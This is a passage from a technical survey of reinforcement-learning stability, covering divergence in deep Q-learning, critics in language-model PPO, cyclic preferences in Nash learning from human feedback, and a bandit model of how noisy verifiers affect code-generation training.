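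They defined divergence in two ways. A run was unbounded if its numbers overflowed. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$ in magnitude. A run showed "soft divergence", the milder failure, if any estimate exceeded that bound.

No run was unbounded, but soft divergence was common. These are the rates for plain Q-learning, which has no target network:

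| Ingredient | Setting expected to be safer | Setting expected to be riskier |
|---|---|---|
| **Bootstrapping** | after ten steps: 21% | after one step: 94% |
| **Off-policy data** | even replay: 52% | strongest emphasis: 77% |
| **Function approximation** | larger network: 67% | small network: 53% |

So the small model correctly predicted the direction of the effects of bootstrapping and off-policy data. Larger networks diverged more often under plain Q-learning, although they also played better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they might behave more like a table, with less interference between states. Double Q-learning and target Q-learning were the most stable rules they tried. Under double Q-learning, network size made little difference, and about 10% of runs exceeded the limit.

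Comparing the update rules also revealed a cause of instability that is absent from the two-state example. Q-learning builds its target from the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. The estimates passed 100 in 61% of plain Q-learning runs, but in only 33% of runs with a variant that corrected this bias and still bootstrapped from the network in training. Double Q-learning also corrects the bias, but it bootstraps from a target network. A good part of the soft divergence in Atari therefore came from overestimation, which can't occur in the two-state example because it has no noise and no choice of action.

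Estimates often climbed above a million and then came back below 100. The original example can't do this, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that it can with one more parameter. They set the two values to $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$ and let the learner adjust $u$ too. As $w$ grows, $u$ also rises, which moves the ratio of the two values closer to 1. The first state's target is then no longer so far above its estimate, and both values eventually fall to zero.

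The optimiser may also help explain why no run overflowed. The agents used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the two-state example, that would turn exponential growth into roughly linear growth. The runs were also fairly short, at about 20 million frames each. The experiment is good evidence that unbounded divergence is rare in ordinary deep Q-learning, but it doesn't show that the shape of the networks prevents it. Soft divergence wasn't harmless either, since agents generally played worse under settings that produced unrealistic estimates.

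### Doing without the target network

A target network takes up memory, and its values are always out of date, which slows learning. Since 2024, several groups have tried to get the same stability in other ways. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proved that TD learning can converge off-policy without a target network or a replay buffer if the network is wide enough, has a penalty on its weights, and uses LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size for each input.

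A version of the argument with one weight shows why this works. Let $a$ be the number that multiplies the weight in the current state's value, and $b$ the number that multiplies it in the next state's. With zero reward, an update changes the weight in proportion to $\gamma ab-a^2$. In the two-state example $a=1$ and $b=2$, which gives $2\gamma-1$ again. Completing the square gives

$$\gamma ab-a^2\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2b^2}{4}$$

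If normalisation keeps $b$ from exceeding 1, the growth rate is at most $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$, whichever policy generated the data. A penalty that shrinks the weight slightly faster than this will stop the explosion. A strong penalty would also pull correct estimates towards zero, so Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly.

They then tested the method on Baird's counterexample, where it converged. LayerNorm contributed most to this, and the penalty alone made relatively little difference. In all their other environments, LayerNorm was enough without the penalty. Their algorithm, PQN, reached human-level scores on 40 of the 57 Atari games. It also matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate extension of DQN, though it needed more game frames.

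PQN also weakens the other ingredients. It learns from many copies of the game running in parallel, so its data stay close to the current policy, and it works best with multi-step targets. Its Atari scores therefore don't test the theorem cleanly, although removing LayerNorm clearly lowered them.

Stable training can still be slow. Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, removed the target network from a DQN that already had LayerNorm, and performance averaged over training on 15 Atari games fell by 10%. Keeping an old copy of only the last layer recovered part of that drop. When the network also learned nine successive rounds of bootstrapping in parallel, it did 6% better than the version with a full target network, with about half as many parameters.

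A stricter version of the problem also removes the replay buffer and batches, so the learner uses each step of experience once and then discards it. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) found that standard deep methods fail in this setting even after tuning, and introduced algorithms that learn reliably. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on them by choosing each step size for its effect on the network's output instead of on its weights. But target networks "remain the de facto standard" in value-based learning, according to *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

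### Which language-model methods have a value network

Value learning came into language-model training mainly through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm before GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of the text so far at every token, and computes advantages from those estimates. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, use the average reward of a group of answers instead. Neither has a value network, so exploding value estimates can't occur in either. Dropping the critic also saves close to half a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

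*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent methods that still train a critic, VAPO and SAO. In PPO and its relatives, a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the amount of bootstrapping, and at $\lambda=1$ there is none. The critic's training and the policy's advantages can use different values of $\lambda$. Bootstrapping can create the feedback loop of the two-state example only in the critic's training, where the critic learns from its own estimates. Wei and colleagues set the critic's $\lambda$ to 1, so its task becomes ordinary prediction of the final reward.

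A critic can ruin a training run even when its value estimates don't explode. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. Its answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from the AIME, a competition for American school students. The researchers had started the critic from a reward model, as is common. Reward models learn to score finished answers and tend to give low scores to unfinished ones, so the early tokens received inflated advantages and training favoured short answers. Bootstrapping also meant that the critic learned little about the start of a long answer, because at $\lambda=0.95$ the final reward's direct contribution shrinks to about 0.00004 of its full size 200 tokens before the end.

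Training the critic before the policy raised the AIME score to 29.4%, and using a separate value of $\lambda$ for each raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The 29.4% run scored almost the same as another run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the critic's bootstrapping. Yuan and colleagues warn that bootstrapped targets tend to be unstable, but the faults they document are bias and a fading signal.

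Critics could become more common as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in 96 language-model runs and found that PPO generally did better with small batches. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the compute. The two tied when both used 2,048. In mathematics, once batches reached 1,024, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on bootstrapping to estimate advantages. A larger batch averages out noise but doesn't correct the critic's errors.

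The two-state example would apply more directly to a critic that bootstrapped its targets while learning from an older policy's answers. (Old answers also affect the policy update, which is a separate problem.) Even then, an explosion seems unlikely, because most current language models normalise their internal signals just before the output layer, much as LayerNorm does in PQN. However, Gallici and colleagues' proof doesn't cover networks of that kind.

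## Cyclic preferences: from matrix games to Stratego to language models

Many language models learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. When a model's answers compete with other answers from the same model, training is a game again, unlike training against a fixed verifier, which involves no opponent. The policy can then cycle, as it does in matching pennies. The main remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Its effect on two players is easy to calculate, and researchers have since used it to train programs that play the board game Stratego and to train language models.

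### A penalty that damps the circle

Take the game $\min_x\max_y xy$ again, whose eigenvalues are $\pm i$, and charge each player for its distance from the equilibrium, with strength $t$:

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy+\frac t2x^2-\frac t2y^2$$

The players then move according to

$$\dot x=-y-tx,\qquad \dot y=x-ty$$

and the eigenvalues become $-t\pm i$. Play rotates as fast as before, but each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $e^{-2\pi t}$, which is 0.53 at $t=0.1$. Forgetting had the same effect on Galla and Farmer's players.

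The replicator equation needs this added damping outside zero-sum games too. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) explains that, in any game, the equation has no attractor among the policies that give every action some probability, so it can't reliably pull players towards an equilibrium that mixes all their actions.

With finite steps of size $h$, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance by $(1-ht)^2+h^2$. This is below 1 when

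$$h<\frac{2t}{1+t^2}$$

For weak penalties, the limit is roughly proportional to $t$, and at $t=0.1$ it is about 0.2. It peaks at 1 when $t=1$. With stronger penalties, the steps must be smaller again because the penalty itself makes the players overshoot.

With $h=t=0.1$, the distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, exactly as it did under extragradient with the same step size. The two match because, in this game, extragradient adds the same terms to the update as a penalty of strength $h$.

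### The penalty moves the fixed point

The calculation so far centres the penalty on the equilibrium, which the players don't know in advance. In practice the penalty pulls them towards a reference policy at some other point $(a,b)$. Setting the speeds to zero then gives the fixed point

$$x=\frac{t^2a-tb}{1+t^2},\qquad y=\frac{ta+t^2b}{1+t^2}$$

The players settle at a point whose distance from the true equilibrium is $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ times the reference's distance. Suppose the reference policies in matching pennies both show heads 90% of the time, so $a=b=0.4$. At $t=0.1$, the mismatcher settles at 46.4% heads and the matcher at 54.4%. A weaker penalty would reduce this bias, but it would also damp the motion more slowly and require smaller steps.

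Renewing the reference avoids this trade-off. The players learn until they settle, adopt the result as the new reference, and start again. Each round shrinks the remaining distance to the equilibrium by the same factor, so after a second round the players are at 49.5% and 49.7%. Enough rounds lead to the exact equilibrium for any $t$. But the players must settle between renewals, because a reference equal to the current policy exerts no pull. If they renewed it at every step, they would move as if there were no penalty.

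Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended this reasoning to games with many moves and hidden information. They showed that unpenalised learning is recurrent in these games, as it is in matrix games. When they added a regularising term to the rewards, learning converged in monotone games, a class that includes two-player zero-sum games. Adapting that term during learning made it converge to the exact Nash equilibrium.

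### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side arranges its pieces in secret and learns what an enemy piece is only by fighting it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned the game from scratch by playing against itself. Its core algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats the three steps of the small model: add the penalty to the rewards, learn until play settles, and update the reference.

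DeepNash replaces the table of probabilities with a deep neural network, which handles both the secret arrangement and the moves. It also changes how the policy learns. DeepNash uses neural replicator dynamics, the method of Hennes and colleagues, which drops the factor of $\pi(a)$ from the softmax policy gradient's logit update:

$$\Delta y(a)=\eta\,[u(a)-\bar u]$$

The probabilities then follow the replicator equation. This matters in a game that cycles, because the best action now may be one with a probability near zero, and the softmax gradient raises such probabilities very slowly. On its own, neural replicator dynamics would reproduce the replicator equation's cycles, so DeepNash still needs the penalty.

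DeepNash reached the level of human experts without searching ahead or building an explicit model of its opponent. Its developers tested it against eight of the best Stratego programs and against expert players on Gravon, an online games site. They report that, in practice, repeating the three steps led to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Strong play is only indirect evidence for that last claim. A policy is close to equilibrium if no opponent can do much better than break even against it, and Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute the best possible opponent. Good results also don't show how much the penalty contributed and how much came from the network. Still, a remedy from a two-variable model worked in a very large game. In Stratego, one player's win is always the other's loss, which is the property the theory depends on most.

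### Three answers that beat one another

The usual way to train a language model on comparisons is to fit a reward model first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(y)-r(y')]}}$$

Scores put all the answers in a single order, so this model can't represent a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses an old example from voting theory to show how a cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. One group of annotators ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. If the groups are equally large, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

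A reward model fitted to these annotators depends on which pairs they compared. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fitted odds are two to one for A over B and for B over C. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of four to one, or 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. A policy trained on that reward without a KL penalty would always answer A. If the data contained only B against C and C against A, it would always answer B. If all three pairs appear equally often, all three answers get the same score, so the reward doesn't favor any of them.

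Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use scores. Two policies play a game in which each produces an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The Nash equilibrium is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. In the example, it gives each answer a probability of one third. A policy that always answered A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with C.

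The method usually adds a KL penalty for each player. Writing $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ for the first policy's win rate, the game is

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The two players have symmetric roles, so one policy can play both. For a softmax policy that learns by small multiplicative-weights steps, with the uniform policy as the reference, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium of the three-answer game are

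$$-\beta\pm\frac{\sqrt3}{18}\,i$$

The imaginary part is only about 0.096, because a majority of two thirds is a mild preference. One rotation therefore takes about 65 units of time. At $\beta=0.1$ the distance from equilibrium falls to less than 1% of its starting value in one rotation, so there is hardly any cycling to correct. At $\beta=0.01$ it falls to 52%. If the judge always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the rotation would be three times as fast, and at $\beta=0.01$ the distance would fall only to about 80% in one rotation. Whether cycling is a practical problem therefore depends on how one-sided the preferences are, as well as on whether they form a cycle.

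A mixed equilibrium may not be what users want either. Pásztor and colleagues point out that random variation between answers is undesirable where people need consistency. In their alternative, one policy commits to an answer, and a second policy sees that answer and tries to improve it. When a user asks for repeated improvements, the second policy moves around the cycle, so the user soon sees all three answers. In their experiments, on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the second policy consistently beat the Nash baselines, and the first performed about as well as an approximate Nash policy.

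### What the successors prove

For language models, the last iterate has to converge, not just the average policy. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compares Nash-MD's guarantee with those of later methods. With step size $\eta$, Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game exponentially fast, but only to within an error of order $\eta/\beta$.

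Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, also renews its reference. It therefore eventually reaches the equilibrium of the original game, with no such residual error, but without a bound on how long that takes.

EGPO combines the penalty with an extragradient step. Zhou and colleagues proved that its KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per update. Noise in the comparisons leaves a constant error but doesn't slow convergence. With a uniform reference, a weak enough penalty and exact updates, EGPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the original equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

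These guarantees mean little for language models, because the theorem requires a step size $\eta\le1/(\beta+2N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. With ten answers and $\beta=0.01$, reducing the KL divergence by a factor of $e$ takes about 2,100 updates at the largest allowed step. With a million answers, far fewer than a language model can write, it takes about 20 million updates even at $\beta=0.1$. The exact method also requires sampling pairs of answers uniformly from everything the model could write. Most such texts are gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled varied answers from the current model.

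In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the theory closer to neural networks. They started with Online IPO, a simple method in which the policy learns from comparisons between pairs of its own answers. They proved that it converges for policies with shared parameters if the penalty is strong enough and the network meets certain technical conditions. They don't know whether convergence requires the strong penalty or only their proof does.

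Their own method removes the requirement by using both the original model, which never changes, and a recent version of the policy as references. In the two-variable game, this amounts to a penalty of strength $t$ towards a fixed point and another of strength $s$ towards a moving one. During each round, the two penalties together damp the players' motion with strength $t+s$. Once the players stop moving, the moving reference coincides with their position, so its penalty has no effect and the bias is only what $t$ alone would cause. With $t=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the limit on the step size rises from 0.02 to about 0.22, and the players still converge to the same point.

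This differs from MPO, which renews its only reference. Tiapkin and colleagues want the policy to stay near the original model because that model already writes well, so they partly intend the bias. The practical version, Nash Prox, continuously updates the moving reference as an average of recent parameters.

### Tests on small games

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on random preference tables with ten answers, drawing each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. EGPO's distance from equilibrium fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts, while Nash-MD levelled off at a larger error. EGPO's lead was greatest at $\beta=0.01$. Under larger penalties, plain mirror descent (multiplicative weights with the penalty and no extragradient step) did about as well as EGPO. The eigenvalues of the three-answer game suggest that this is because a larger penalty damps the rotation quickly by itself, so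 the extragradient step adds little.

Tiapkin and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors with deterministic outcomes, $\beta=0.01$ and a reference policy that played the three actions 61%, 33% and 6% of the time. At the penalised equilibrium, the probability of each action is within two percentage points of one third. EGPO and Nash Prox followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO did better early on and Nash Prox did better later, but none of the three methods improved at every step.

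Their larger test had 100 actions and preferences that changed with a random context, so the policy had to be a neural network. Over 25 seeds, Nash Prox ended closest to equilibrium. EGPO's extra step was not enough to stabilise the network. Online DPO diverged; it learns from the same kind of comparisons but assumes that every answer has a score.

### Tests on language models

For their language-model test, Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A second copy of the model, trained on human preference data, judged the responses. The table gives each method's best win rate against the starting model over ten passes through the data. The last column gives EGPO's win rates in direct comparisons between the two best saved versions of each method.

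| Method | Win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against this method |
|---|---|---|
| **EGPO** | 77.4% | – |
| **Nash-MD** | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| **Mirror descent** | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| **MPO** | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| **Online IPO** | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| **Nash-MD, policy-gradient version** | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The evaluation used only 100 prompts, with ten answers to each, so EGPO's lead over MPO could be noise. The judge that scored the final answers had also supplied the training signal, so a different judge or a panel of people might rank the methods differently. The penalty of 0.1 is strong enough to damp a two-thirds cycle almost completely within one turn. Plain mirror descent did as well as Nash-MD against the starting model, although its guarantee covers only the average policy.

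Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on a general collection of prompts. A two-billion-parameter model judged its answers during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged its answers to held-out prompts afterwards. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO. The last two figures have a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this test because they estimated that each configuration would need about 1,000 GPU-hours.

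Online DPO came second and beat Online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, although it had diverged in the matrix game. Online DPO assumes a score for every answer, so it should have done badly if cycles had dominated the judge's preferences.

The chosen settings suggest another explanation for Nash Prox's lead. Online IPO worked best with a penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the original model. Nash Prox worked best with a penalty of 0.001 for moving away from the original model and 0.01 for moving away from the moving reference. The total penalty was almost the same, but the pull towards the original model was only a tenth as strong. Nash Prox may have won because it let the model change more without becoming unstable, which would be useful even if preferences never cycled.

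### How often preferences cycle

Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier reports of preference cycles in human feedback and in annotations by language models. The effect on training, however, depends on how often cycles occur among the answers that a model actually writes. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tiapkin and colleagues measured this for their judges, so it is unknown how much a method for handling cycles could have helped.

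Zhou and colleagues' direct comparisons put all six methods and the starting model in one consistent order, with no cycle. They call their judge non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly, even though Nash-MD beat the starting model by a larger margin than MPO did. The four models of Tiapkin and colleagues also form a consistent order.

Even a cycle among models wouldn't prove that there are cycles among answers. Suppose every answer has a fixed quality and the better of two answers always wins. One model writes answers of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another writes 1, 6 and 8, and a third writes 3, 5 and 7. The first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five comparisons out of nine. The underlying game still has a simple equilibrium, which is to write the best available answer every time.

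Counting cycles among individual answers has the opposite problem, because a noisy judge produces cycles even when the true preferences have none. A judge that flips a coin for each pair creates a cycle in a quarter of triples. If three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently, 9% of triples look cyclic. At 80% accuracy, 16% do.

Real judges are noisy enough for this to matter. In the final evaluation by Tiapkin and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter judge changed its choice in about 40% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, and they dropped those comparisons. There is no simple way to convert this sensitivity to order into a measure of intransitivity, but it does make a count based on one comparison per pair nearly useless. A sound count would repeat each comparison in both orders and include only triples with a clear winner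 in every pair.

Voting theory gives a rough baseline for how often a group's preferences form a cycle. If every annotator in a large group ranked three answers at random, the majority preferences would be cyclic in about 8.8% of triples. Annotators who mostly agree on what makes an answer good should produce fewer cycles. But the example with three groups shows that a particular pattern of disagreement can guarantee a cycle, so the rate may vary a lot between, say, arithmetic and political questions.

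### Separating the order from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a preference model that splits each comparison into two parts. They take the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ and write

$$\ln\frac{P(y\succ y')}{P(y'\succ y)}=r(y)-r(y')+c(y,y')$$

The scores $r$ give a single ranking, and $c$ is a purely cyclic remainder that averages to zero over all opponents. Huang and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that this split is always possible and unique. In the three-answer example, the scores are equal and the whole preference is cyclic.

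They also identified a weakness in the General Preference Model, an earlier design that represents both parts with a single set of vectors. For any fixed vector length, there is some cycle that it can't represent together with an answer that beats every answer in the cycle. A separate score solves this because the dominant answer can have a high score.

On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the hybrid improved on the earlier designs, by 1.23% with Gemma 2B, for example. It did especially well on questions where several answers are equally good, but those are ties rather than cycles. Huang and colleagues then trained language models with a method that starts with the scores and gradually adds the cyclic part. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed rival. The best model won 44.75% of comparisons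 on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjustment for answer length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Both results were well above those of SPPO, an earlier self-play method, with either of the older preference models. The preference model and the training schedule both differ in that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of representing cycles.

Adding a cyclic part can improve the fit even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. A is clearly the best answer, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two figures imply that A beats C 94% of the time, and the split assigns the discrepancy to $c$. A better fit from adding a cyclic part is therefore not evidence that real preferences are cyclic.

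Other gains in this line of work are unrelated to cycling. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, proved that a standard iterative method can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. In their worst case, the starting model almost never writes the answers that would expose a weakness in its policy, so the learner gets no comparisons that include them. This difficulty does not arise in the small games, where players score every action. Nan and colleagues added a search for such answers and trained Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B Instruct. They report consistent gains over both reward-based and Nash methods with the same amount of computation, which they attribute to the exploration.

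So the published gains don't show that these methods work by preventing cycling. The split by Huang and colleagues makes this testable. One could train the same model twice with the same Nash method, once on the full preference and once on the scores alone, and judge both by the full preference. If the two models did equally well, the cyclic part would have contributed nothing. One could also repeat both runs with a method that has no protection against cycling. If the Nash method kept its lead over that method when both were trained on the scores alone, the lead would come from something else, such as better regularisation or more varied samples.

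## A bandit model of a faulty verifier, tested on code generation

A model trained against a fixed verifier has no opponent to make it cycle, but verifiers make mistakes. A verifier that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and one that runs software tests may pass a program that fails on inputs the tests leave out. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such mistakes only slow learning or can also change its outcome. They built a bandit model, then tested it by training a language model to write Python.

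### Two error rates and one number

A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a false negative is a right answer that doesn't. Write $\delta_{\rm FP}$ for the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\delta_{\rm FN}$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. The outcome in the bandit model depends mainly on

$$J=1-\delta_{\rm FN}-\delta_{\rm FP}$$

$J$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has $J=1$ and a coin toss has $J=0$. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, $J$ is negative.

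Measured error rates usually give a positive $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. It cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

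### From many answers to one equation

A language model can write a vast number of answers to a problem, but most follow one of a few approaches, which Rad and colleagues call modes. They treat each mode as one action in a bandit and sort the modes into correct and incorrect. Let $p$ be the total probability of the incorrect modes, so accuracy on the problem is $1-p$.

The derivation is short when there is one mode of each kind. Let $z$ be the logit of a wrong answer, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A wrong answer changes $z$ by its advantage times $1-p$, and a right answer changes it by its advantage times $-p$. Wrong answers turn up with probability $p$ and right ones with probability $1-p$. If their average advantages are $A_w$ and $A_r$, the average change is

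$$\Delta z\;\propto\;p(1-p)\,(A_w-A_r)$$

GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which cancels in the difference, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Right answers earn $1-\delta_{\rm FN}$ on average and wrong ones earn $\delta_{\rm FP}$, so their rewards differ by $J$ and their advantages by $J/\sigma$. Converting the logit to a probability brings in another factor of $p(1-p)$, which gives

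$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is the softmax policy gradient for a two-action bandit, with $J/\sigma$ in place of the difference in reward and a different constant factor, which only changes the unit of time. The verifier accepts a fraction $q=\delta_{\rm FP}\,p+(1-\delta_{\rm FN})(1-p)$ of all answers, and $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so $\sigma$ changes as the model learns. With a perfect verifier, the learning speed is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so learning is fastest on problems the model solves half the time.

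With $K$ correct and $M$ incorrect modes, the learning speed is multiplied by an extra factor between $1/K+1/M$ and 2. Learning is slower when the probability is spread over many modes. One correct mode also tends to crowd out the others, but this doesn't affect whether $p$ rises or falls.

### What happens at $J=0$

Every other factor in the equation is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls to 0 and the model learns to solve the problem, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ rises to 1. The fixed points at $p=0$ and $p=1$ exchange stability as $J$ passes zero, which is a bifurcation. At $J=0$, $p$ does not change on average, whatever its value. Even a perfect verifier can't help with a problem that the model never solves, because there is no right answer to reward.

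Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that training at $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. In their equation, however, the delay also depends on the type of error, through $\sigma$. With $\eta=1$, going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes 14 units of time with a perfect verifier. At $J=0.3$, it takes 27 units if all the errors are false positives and 144 if they are all false negatives.

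This is because, at high accuracy, a verifier without false negatives gives almost every answer the same reward, so $\sigma$ is small and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. With false negatives, $\sigma$ stays large. In the long run, $p$ shrinks like $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only like $1/t$ with them.

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ adds a pull towards the reference model's own probability of a wrong answer, $p_{\rm ref}$:

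$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2-\beta\,p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_{\rm ref}}{1-p_{\rm ref}}\right]$$

For any positive $\beta$, there is now exactly one stable fixed point, strictly between 0 and 1. It is below $p_{\rm ref}$ when $J$ is positive, equal to it when $J=0$, and above it when $J$ is negative, so the outcome changes smoothly as $J$ passes zero.

If the reference model solves 12.8% of problems and $\beta$ is a tenth of $\eta$, accuracy settles at about 85% with a perfect verifier, at 53% when $J=0.3$ and all the errors are false negatives, and at 11% when $J=-0.1$. The KL penalty prevents the collapse but makes the final accuracy depend on the noise, so "rate, not fate" holds only without the penalty.

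### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 10,239 programming problems and measured its accuracy on 594 others. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers, no KL penalty and 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They checked each program with software tests, then flipped the pass-or-fail results at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

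The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The last two columns below give the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers at that accuracy ($p=0.872$), first from the formula $J/\sigma$ and then averaged over all possible groups of eight.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | $J/\sigma$ | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
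| **1.0** | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 2.99 | 2.26 |
| **0.7** | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| **0.3** | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| **0.3** | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| **0.0** | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| **−0.1** | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Accuracy rose at every positive $J$, barely moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1, matching the direction the bandit model predicted in each case. The experiment can't show that the noisy runs would end at the same accuracy as the clean one, because accuracy at the positive settings was only 14.6 to 20.8% when training stopped. The curves would have looked much the same up to that point if each run had a different maximum accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the long-run behaviour.

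### Which errors cost more

At $J=0.3$, false negatives hurt accuracy less than false positives did. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their late-time rates, but those rates imply the opposite. Without false negatives, $p$ should shrink like $1/t^2$, the faster of the two rates, yet that setting ended with the lower accuracy.

The late-time rates are irrelevant to a model that solves 15% of its problems. The initial speed does predict the observed order, since $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 without false positives and 0.68 without false negatives. When most answers are wrong, a verifier with no false positives rewards only about 4% of answers, so $\sigma$ is just 0.19. A verifier with no false negatives rewards 74% of them, and $\sigma$ is 0.44.

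The formula works less well for the run at $J=0.7$. It predicts that this run would start at almost the same speed as the better run at $J=0.3$, but the run gained nearly twice as much. Group size is probably the reason, since the formula assumes very large groups. If the verifier rewards only 4% of answers, 73% of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer, so all their advantages are zero. Taking this into account puts the four positive settings in the order that Rad and colleagues observed.

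The equation also implies that, at equal $J$, a verifier with only false positives slows learning more than one with only false negatives when the model solves fewer than half its problems, and less when it solves more than half. At exactly half, the two give the same speed. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that they do more harm at equal $J$. But no run in the experiment got above 21% accuracy, so the evidence covers only the range where the equation also predicts that false positives are worse. Repeating the test with a model that already solves 80% of the problems would check the predicted reversal.

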